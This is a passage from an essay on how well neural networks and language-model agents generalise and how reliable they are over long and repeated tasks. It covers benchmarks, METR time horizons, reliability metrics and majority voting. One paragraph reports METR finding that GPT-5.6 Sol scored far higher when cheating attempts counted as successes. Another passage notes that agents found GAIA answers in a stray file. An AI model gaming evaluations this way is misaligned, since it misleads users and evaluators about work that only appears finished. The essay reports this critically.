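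This result is strong evidence against the view that standard networks cannot combine known parts systematically. However, the network still failed when the output had to be longer than any it had practised, so it had learned to combine words only in the ways it had practised in training. It is hard to say whether people are different in kind, because the adults who took the test had been practising new combinations since they learned to talk.

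### Altered sums and longer puzzles

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) looked for similar failures in large language models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, although the drop was small for the best ones.

Adding an irrelevant remark had a much bigger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering.

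In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus described *GSM-Symbolic*, an October paper by six Apple researchers, as "basically showing the same thing" as his 1998 experiment. That comparison goes too far. His networks were never trained on a 1 in the last place, whereas every word in the kiwi problem is familiar, so the difficulty is closer to shortcut learning. A model may have learned that every number in a school problem should be used, which is nearly always true.

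The results with changed names and numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that chance could account for much of the variation in scores between versions. For example, if a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points. Across 50 sets of 100 problems, its best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart, with no change in its ability. They also noted that some of the new versions used larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. Neither objection explains why scores dropped when irrelevant remarks were added.

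Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) followed this with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles that a researcher can make steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models that reasoned before answering did well on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten discs. They also wrote less reasoning as they neared that point, although they were still well below their output limit. Giving them an algorithm for solving the puzzle made little difference.

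Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply he wrote with the help of a Claude model. He pointed out that the largest puzzles need more text than the models could produce, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. He also found that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

The first point is right about 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. But ten discs take only 1,023 moves, which would fit easily, so the limit can't explain the failures there. A single wrong move counted as failure, and most people would also slip somewhere in a thousand moves. This part of the study therefore seems to measure careful execution more than the ability to find a rule.

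In the same paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the internet, so the model may have seen few of them in training. This would fit Chollet's claim that a language model's success depends more on how familiar a task is than on how complex it is.

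### Games with unfamiliar rules

Chollet designed the ARC tests to separate reasoning from familiarity. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, but OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% that December by reasoning for much longer.

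ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, and then win. People can solve all the games. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions Astra took with a baseline from about 500 members of the public. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, because even a model that eventually won might have to explore much more. Instead, Astra wrote the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan.

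This result is hard to reconcile with *Deep Learning with Python*, which says that a language model is "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. It also says that greater scale has brought no progress on adapting to novelty, and that the weakness is inherent to curve fitting. Chollet could reply that a model that writes out and revises its own rules is doing more than reading off a fitted curve, and he may be right, but that model is still a trained network.

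The games may not have been entirely unfamiliar, since ARC Prize published some of them in March and developers could have trained models on similar ones. All the games are also deterministic and have a definite goal. The score also depended on the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that kept its earlier reasoning available between moves, but at best 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, which keeps only the notes the model writes. The first set-up seems the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their earlier thinking during the test. But someone who used Astra with software that didn't keep its reasoning would have found it far less dependable.

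### New mathematics

An unsolved research problem is a better test of novelty than a game, because its solution can't be in the training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said this was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics.

Two larger results followed in October, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are usually much more spread out than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, which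 both follow from local smoothing. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key to the proof was a newly constructed differential equation.

The other result overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given a certain type of formula with *n* variables, each either true or false, the problem is to decide whether any choice of values makes the formula true. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that the worst case takes exponential time, meaning that for some fixed *c* above zero, no method could always finish within 2^(*cn*) steps (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

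Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that, for every constant *c* > 0, takes less than 2^(*cn*) time once *n* is large enough. The method also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model discovered it, and OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis from its own model. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

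The refutation is especially good evidence of novelty because most specialists believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had assumed it. A model that could only repeat the prevailing view in its training text would have said the hypothesis was true. A sceptic can still say that the models recombined known techniques. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that, after the May result, mathematicians found very similar ideas in earlier papers that the model hadn't credited. But human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known techniques. If recombining them can settle questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, then being restricted to recombination isn't much of a limit.

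The refutation has no practical use as it stands. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This does not undermine the theorem, which is about what happens as formulas grow without limit.

The recent searches for elliptic curves involved less novelty. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. The last human improvement to the record for highest known rank took 18 years, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. In August 2026, Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 in a search that took days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. By November the record was at least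 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces these gains to a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The AI systems applied it faster and further than people had. It is still unknown whether ranks have an upper limit.

### From rare successes to everyday use

A proof can be completely dependable even if the system that found it usually fails. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 0.1% chance of success and a proof checker can recognise a correct answer. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

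1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Someone who asks the same system once and can't check the answer will get a wrong one 99.9% of the time. These numbers are invented, but large efforts of this kind do happen. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The agents may not have been making separate attempts, and their success doesn't show how often the system gets ordinary questions wrong.

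A test with a fixed set of problems is more informative about that. For the second round of the First Proof project, in June 2026, ten mathematicians each contributed a problem they had solved but not published, and experts graded the answers of four AI systems. The best system, which used several chatbots to review and improve the answers of another, got six or seven of the ten right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

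Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested that the unsolved problems weren't necessarily harder but might be further from published work in subject and method. If so, familiarity still made a difference at this level. The autumn's results came from newer models, so the gap may have narrowed since. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reported that the models in the June test also hallucinated often, even when explicitly told to check their references. These models could solve research problems that were new to them and still make mistakes that a careful student would avoid.

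## Reliability over repeated and long tasks

A slip that hardly matters in a short answer can ruin a long one. In 2023 Yann LeCun, who had led the work on the 1989 network that read handwritten digits, turned this into a case against language models under the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Let *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

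P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

PPC Land quotes the formula from LeCun's slides, including the condition "assuming independence of errors". LeCun accepts that training can lower *e*, but thinks that removing the problem requires a model that isn't autoregressive.

### How small errors add up

Write *p* for 1 − *e*, the chance of getting one step right. At *p* = 99%, the chance of a faultless run falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general rule for the length of run, *H*, at which the success rate falls to *s*:

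H = ln(s) / ln(p)

They draw a much more hopeful conclusion from it than LeCun does. Raising *p* from 98% to 99% adds only one point to the score on a short test, but it doubles the number of steps a model can complete half the time, from about 34 to 69. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the tasks models can complete keep getting longer.

We can't use the formula to decide which of them is right, because it applies to anything that makes independent errors and can't undo them, including a clerk copying figures. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, and that the open question is whether real systems' errors are independent and can't be undone.

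### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no planning or recall of facts, so any errors had to come from carrying out the steps. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. Instead, accuracy on each turn fell as the runs went on.

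To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with over 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more.

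So the errors weren't independent either, and both departures from LeCun's assumptions made these models worse than his formula predicts. However, self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that the training rewarded correct results over likely continuations. Another is that the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, so it approached each turn afresh. These versions still write one token at a time, so writing that way doesn't make self-conditioning unavoidable.

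Reasoning also let models handle far more steps in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. With at least 80% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432 and GPT-5 could add up 2,176. If GPT-5's errors had been independent, it would have made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These results are from September 2025 and an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

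LeCun's remaining assumption, that a model can't recover from an error, is the least realistic. A programmer's first draft may contain dozens of errors that never reach the finished program, and an agent that runs its code can also see that something is broken and fix it. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, its rate of lasting errors is 0.1%. It then has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without a lasting error, up from 69 steps if it fixed none. The formula still holds if *e* counts only lasting errors, but it no longer follows that long answers are bound to fail, because *e* then depends on how well the system checks its work.

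### How long a task agents can complete

The most widely cited measurements of long tasks come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the average time skilled professionals take when they complete it successfully. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs an AI agent about six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. This length is in human working time, and the agent itself is usually several times faster.

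| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour |

GPT-5's 80% figure comes from a post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and the 50% figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected a mistake in its calculations. The 80% figure predates that correction.

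In this table the 80% horizon has fallen from a quarter of the 50% horizon to about a twelfth. This suggests that reliability is lagging, though part of the change may come from how the curve was fitted. METR (2026) warned in March that its results are very sensitive to how agents do on very easy tasks. A few failures on those tasks make the fitted curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Over the longer period from 2019 to early 2025, both horizons doubled about every seven months.

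The measurements have become less certain as models have improved. Cotra's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tasks were nearly too easy for it. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR now calls any figure above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon depended heavily on how it scored attempts that broke the rules. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The lower figure is the better guide to reliability, because users can't depend on work that only appears to be finished.

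METR published a new version in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills useful for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

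Outside researchers have tested how reliable the trend is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

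People also fail at some of these tasks, and many would fall short of 99% reliability on a day-long programming task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore looks for the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. However, it is the point where two uncertain curves cross, so a small error in either curve could move it a long way.

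### Whether agents have a half-life

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, tried to work it out from the existing data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *T* as its half-life:

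success(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is LeCun's formula again, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that puts the 99% horizon at about 51 seconds.

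The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicted an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

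Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added a second number, *k*:

success(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. The following table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

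| | Task a tenth as long as the 50% horizon | Task as long as the horizon | Task four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (k = 1) | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| AI agents (k = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 31% |

Models therefore succeed more often on long tasks than LeCun's formula predicts, and less often on short ones. If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes at constant risk, but only about 37 seconds with *k* at 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", which seems right because the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

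A falling risk might mean that agents recover from their mistakes, or only that the tasks vary in difficulty. If half the tasks are easy and half are nearly impossible, agents fail the nearly impossible ones early. The tasks that remain are mostly easy, so the average risk falls even if it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in the original paper, both for tasks of varying difficulty and for people of varying ability. The gap between 0.6 and 0.37 may therefore reflect a human advantage at correcting errors, or only a more mixed group of testers.

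Either way, *k* has hardly changed from one generation of models to the next. Newer models have improved because their risk of failure is lower at every point in the task, which lengthens their horizon at every success rate.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Some users need an agent to complete one long task, while others need it to repeat a short one many times. Two scores describe repeated attempts. If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, then

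pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. A benchmark averages each metric over its tasks. With *p* = 80% and *k* = 4, pass@k is 99.8% and pass^k is 41%. For the agent from earlier that always solves the same eight tasks out of ten, both scores are 80%.

The right score to use depends on whether a success can be recognised. If a proof checker can test each attempt, one success is enough, so pass@k is the relevant score. But an airline whose agent handles the same refund request from four customers needs the agent to be right all four times.

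Real agents fall between the two examples. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each of the mixed tasks half the time, its average would be 50% and its pass^4 would be 35%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, its average would be the same but its pass^4 would be 6%.

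Comparing the two scores therefore shows whether an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, reports both scores for several benchmarks. On τ-bench Banking, a simulation of customer support at a bank, GPT-5.5 solved about 37% of tasks on a single attempt and about 21% on all four attempts. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^4 would have been only 2%, so it was mostly solving the same tasks each time. On TaxBench, a set of real tax questions, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78% on one attempt and 29% on all five. That is the lowest pass^5 possible with a 78% average, so the errors were spread almost evenly over the tasks. The second pattern is harder for users to work around, because they can't learn to avoid a particular group of tasks.

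### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k captures only one of the four dimensions in the study by Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

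The researchers ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of each instruction. In separate runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the names and formats of data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules. These tests produced twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores in the current version of the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

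| Dimension | Metric | How it works | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Types of action | Similarity between runs in the mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in their sequence | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Higher when cost and time vary less | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools ÷ normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
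| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | How often a success got higher confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² | 0.43–0.84 |
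| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Across the 15 agents, it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Reliability rose slowly and unevenly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

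Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the scales. Most agents already scored above 0.9 on fault and environment robustness, which left little room for improvement and held down the growth of the average. It is fairer to compare how far agents fall short of a perfect score. The best agent's shortfall is 58% smaller than the worst agent's on reliability and 76% smaller on accuracy, so reliability still lags, but by less than it appears to from the raw ranges.

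The dimensions improved by different amounts, which the average does not show. Calibration and rule-following improved most clearly, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Agents also tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit but may be harmless if the result is right.

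Calling outcome consistency "low" overstates the problem. With five runs, a task with four successes and one failure scores 0.36, and a three–two split scores 0.04. The best score in the table, 0.87, therefore means that the agent had mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks and the same result every time on the rest. The researchers have corrected a faulty formula in an earlier version of the study, which gave zero to every task with mixed results and so made agents look less consistent than they were. They also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a stray file or on the web.

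An agent can also score well on this metric by failing consistently. The least accurate agent solved only 17% of tasks but scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, higher than most of the others. Someone choosing an agent would want to see accuracy and consistency together, or just pass^k, which counts only repeated success.

Discrimination is the most worrying result. A score of 0.5 means that an agent's confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, with 80% accuracy, scored 0.54. On GAIA, some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

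An agent's calibration score can improve just because its accuracy does. Suppose an agent always says it is 90% confident. At 20% accuracy the gap is 70 points, and its calibration score is 0.3. At 80% accuracy the gap is 10 points and the score rises to 0.9, though the agent's confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for calibration deliberately, but some of the progress in calibration could have come from higher accuracy alone. Discrimination matters more than calibration to someone who has to decide which answers to check.

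The study has other limits. It used one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and other software might give different results. It also used a language model to judge whether agents broke rules. How much the results matter depends on how an agent is used. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

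### Whether reliability will keep lagging

*AI's Reliability Gap* combines this study with ten other benchmarks to argue that AI is unreliable and will probably remain so. On one benchmark, success within three attempts fell from between 75% and 89% to between 4% and 24% when agents had to notice that information they needed was missing and ask for it. On another, Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for about 73% of tasks but secure code for only 29%. The same model had the highest score on AA-Briefcase, which simulates long office projects, with 3%.

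The author gives several reasons to expect AI to remain unreliable. He or she estimates that effective computing power, which includes gains in algorithmic efficiency, grew about 10,000-fold in the four years from 2022 without making AI dependable, and expects shortages of money and electricity to slow further growth. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and most office work has no such check. Businesses also keep changing, so expensive training goes out of date. Scores on τ-bench Banking and on FACTS, a test of factual accuracy, rose more slowly than a general index of AI ability. The author admits that nobody can predict the future of reliability "with any real confidence".

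Much of this evidence measures capability rather than reliability. Most of the ten benchmarks report the share of tasks solved in one attempt, which the essay itself calls a capability score when it criticises other people's forecasts. A 3% score on long office projects shows that the projects were too hard for the model. An agent that failed the same 97% every time and predicted those failures would be quite reliable, though nearly useless. The comparison with the general index has a similar weakness, because τ-bench Banking is one of the tests in that index.

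Slow progress in reliability also doesn't imply that the method has reached its limit. In Ord's original model, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. With *k* at 0.6, the four-year delay becomes about six years. On this view, reliability lags behind capability but improves at the same rate, so a task that agents can barely do today becomes routine some years later rather than immediately.

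The essay's figures also predate the models of late 2026. Its leading systems are mostly GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which GPT-6 Astra has since far surpassed on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but that is again a gain in capability. Factual recall is closer to the essay's concerns, and Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers on it than GPT-5.5 did. The author expected a US government suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 to hold back later models, but newer versions of Fable have since come out. None of this tests the claims about consistency and discrimination, because Princeton University's dashboard has no scores for these newer models.

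The argument about checkable work has held up better. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. No simple program can mark either kind of work, so developers can't reward success on it as easily as they can in coding. Users can't quickly tell a good result from a bad one either, so running the agent ten times doesn't help them much, and they have to depend on its reliability on a single attempt.

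## Building reliable systems from networks that err

Running an agent several times helps only if something can combine its attempts or pick out the good ones. Engineers have long built dependable machines this way from parts they expect to fail. For neural networks, the same approach means assuming that a network will make errors and putting it inside a larger system that outvotes them, catches them or limits the damage.

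### Majority votes and shared errors

The mathematician John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out the theory for electrical circuits. Every component in his circuits has some chance of giving the wrong output, so the designer can't fully trust any of them. The remedy is to run several copies and take the majority answer. If each copy is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

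p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At *p* = 90%, a majority of three is right 72.9% + 24.3% = 97.2% of the time, and a majority of five is right 99.1% of the time. Much worse components can also work, if there are enough of them. In a Web of Stories oral history, a researcher whose group von Neumann advised remembers studying units that were right only slightly more than half the time. If each unit is right 51% of the time, a majority vote among about 13,500 units is right 99% of the time.

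In a circuit, the components that count the votes can fail as well. If a vote-counter fails with probability ε and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε at 1%, the error settles at about 1.03% however many stages there are, as long as the copies' errors remain independent. Without the votes, errors would build up until the output was no better than a coin toss. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarises von Neumann's result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. This requires the final answer to stay spread over many wires, because a single output component will always fail at its own rate. Language models avoid this problem because an ordinary program can count their votes almost perfectly.

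Independence is much harder to get. Suppose again that each answer is right 90% of the time, but half of the errors come from questions that mislead every copy in the same way. Those questions make up 5% of the total, and adding more votes won't help with them.

| Number of votes | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% | 90% |
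| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% | 90% |

Copies of one language model have the same weights, so they are likely to share many errors. A model that recommends walking to the car wash will probably do so most times it is asked. Models from different companies should share fewer errors, but they have learned from much of the same text.

Repeated attempts at a benchmark suggest how much voting could help. GPT-5.5 would gain little on the banking benchmark, where it mostly failed the same tasks each time. On TaxBench, where GPT-5.5 Pro's errors were spread almost evenly across tasks, a majority vote of five attempts would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 78% for a single attempt.

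### A million steps without an error

Voting can also stop errors from accumulating over a long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which reasoning models had failed at around ten discs. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

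Each call asked the model for only one move and the resulting position. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. It left out the long record of earlier moves, so old mistakes and irrelevant text couldn't mislead the model. The system repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then passed the new position to the next call.

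If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it is the first to lead by *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets 99.9% of single moves right, which is roughly what the researchers found for short replies. Without voting, it would almost certainly fail to get through a million moves. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would raise its chance of success to 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. Even if the model got only 90% of moves right, a lead of eight votes would be enough for a 95% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

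These figures assume independent errors. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs never went wrong on the same step. The full run fitted the assumption less well, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Replies that were very long or in the wrong format often came from faulty reasoning, so the system discarded them and asked again. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps.

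The Tower of Hanoi suited the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance how to divide it into steps and gave the model a strategy that always works. Every step has one right answer under that strategy, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches. The full state of the puzzle fits into a short prompt, and the steps are about equally hard. The researchers also knew every right answer beforehand, so they could measure the model's error rate and choose the number of votes before the full run.

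A short conventional program can solve the puzzle too, as Meyerson and colleagues accept. They tested whether a model could carry out a plan and left planning for later work. Their result refutes the idea that long chains of model output are bound to fail. It is weaker evidence about a job such as planning a product launch, where nobody knows the right steps in advance and two good answers may have no words in common. Making each step bigger doesn't easily solve this, because the expected amount of computation for this kind of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

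### Abstention and conformal prediction

When several attempts disagree, or a model's confidence is low, the system can abstain and pass the case to a person. How well this works depends on how well disagreement or low confidence predicts errors. In the Princeton study, the most accurate agent's confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. If that agent abstained on the less confident half of its tasks, it would still be wrong on nearly a fifth of the rest.

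Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, is a way to set the threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the owners of a spam filter want the right label to be among those it outputs at least 95% of the time. They collect 999 recent messages that were not in the training data and label them correctly. For each one they calculate a score,

score = 1 − the probability the filter gave to the right label

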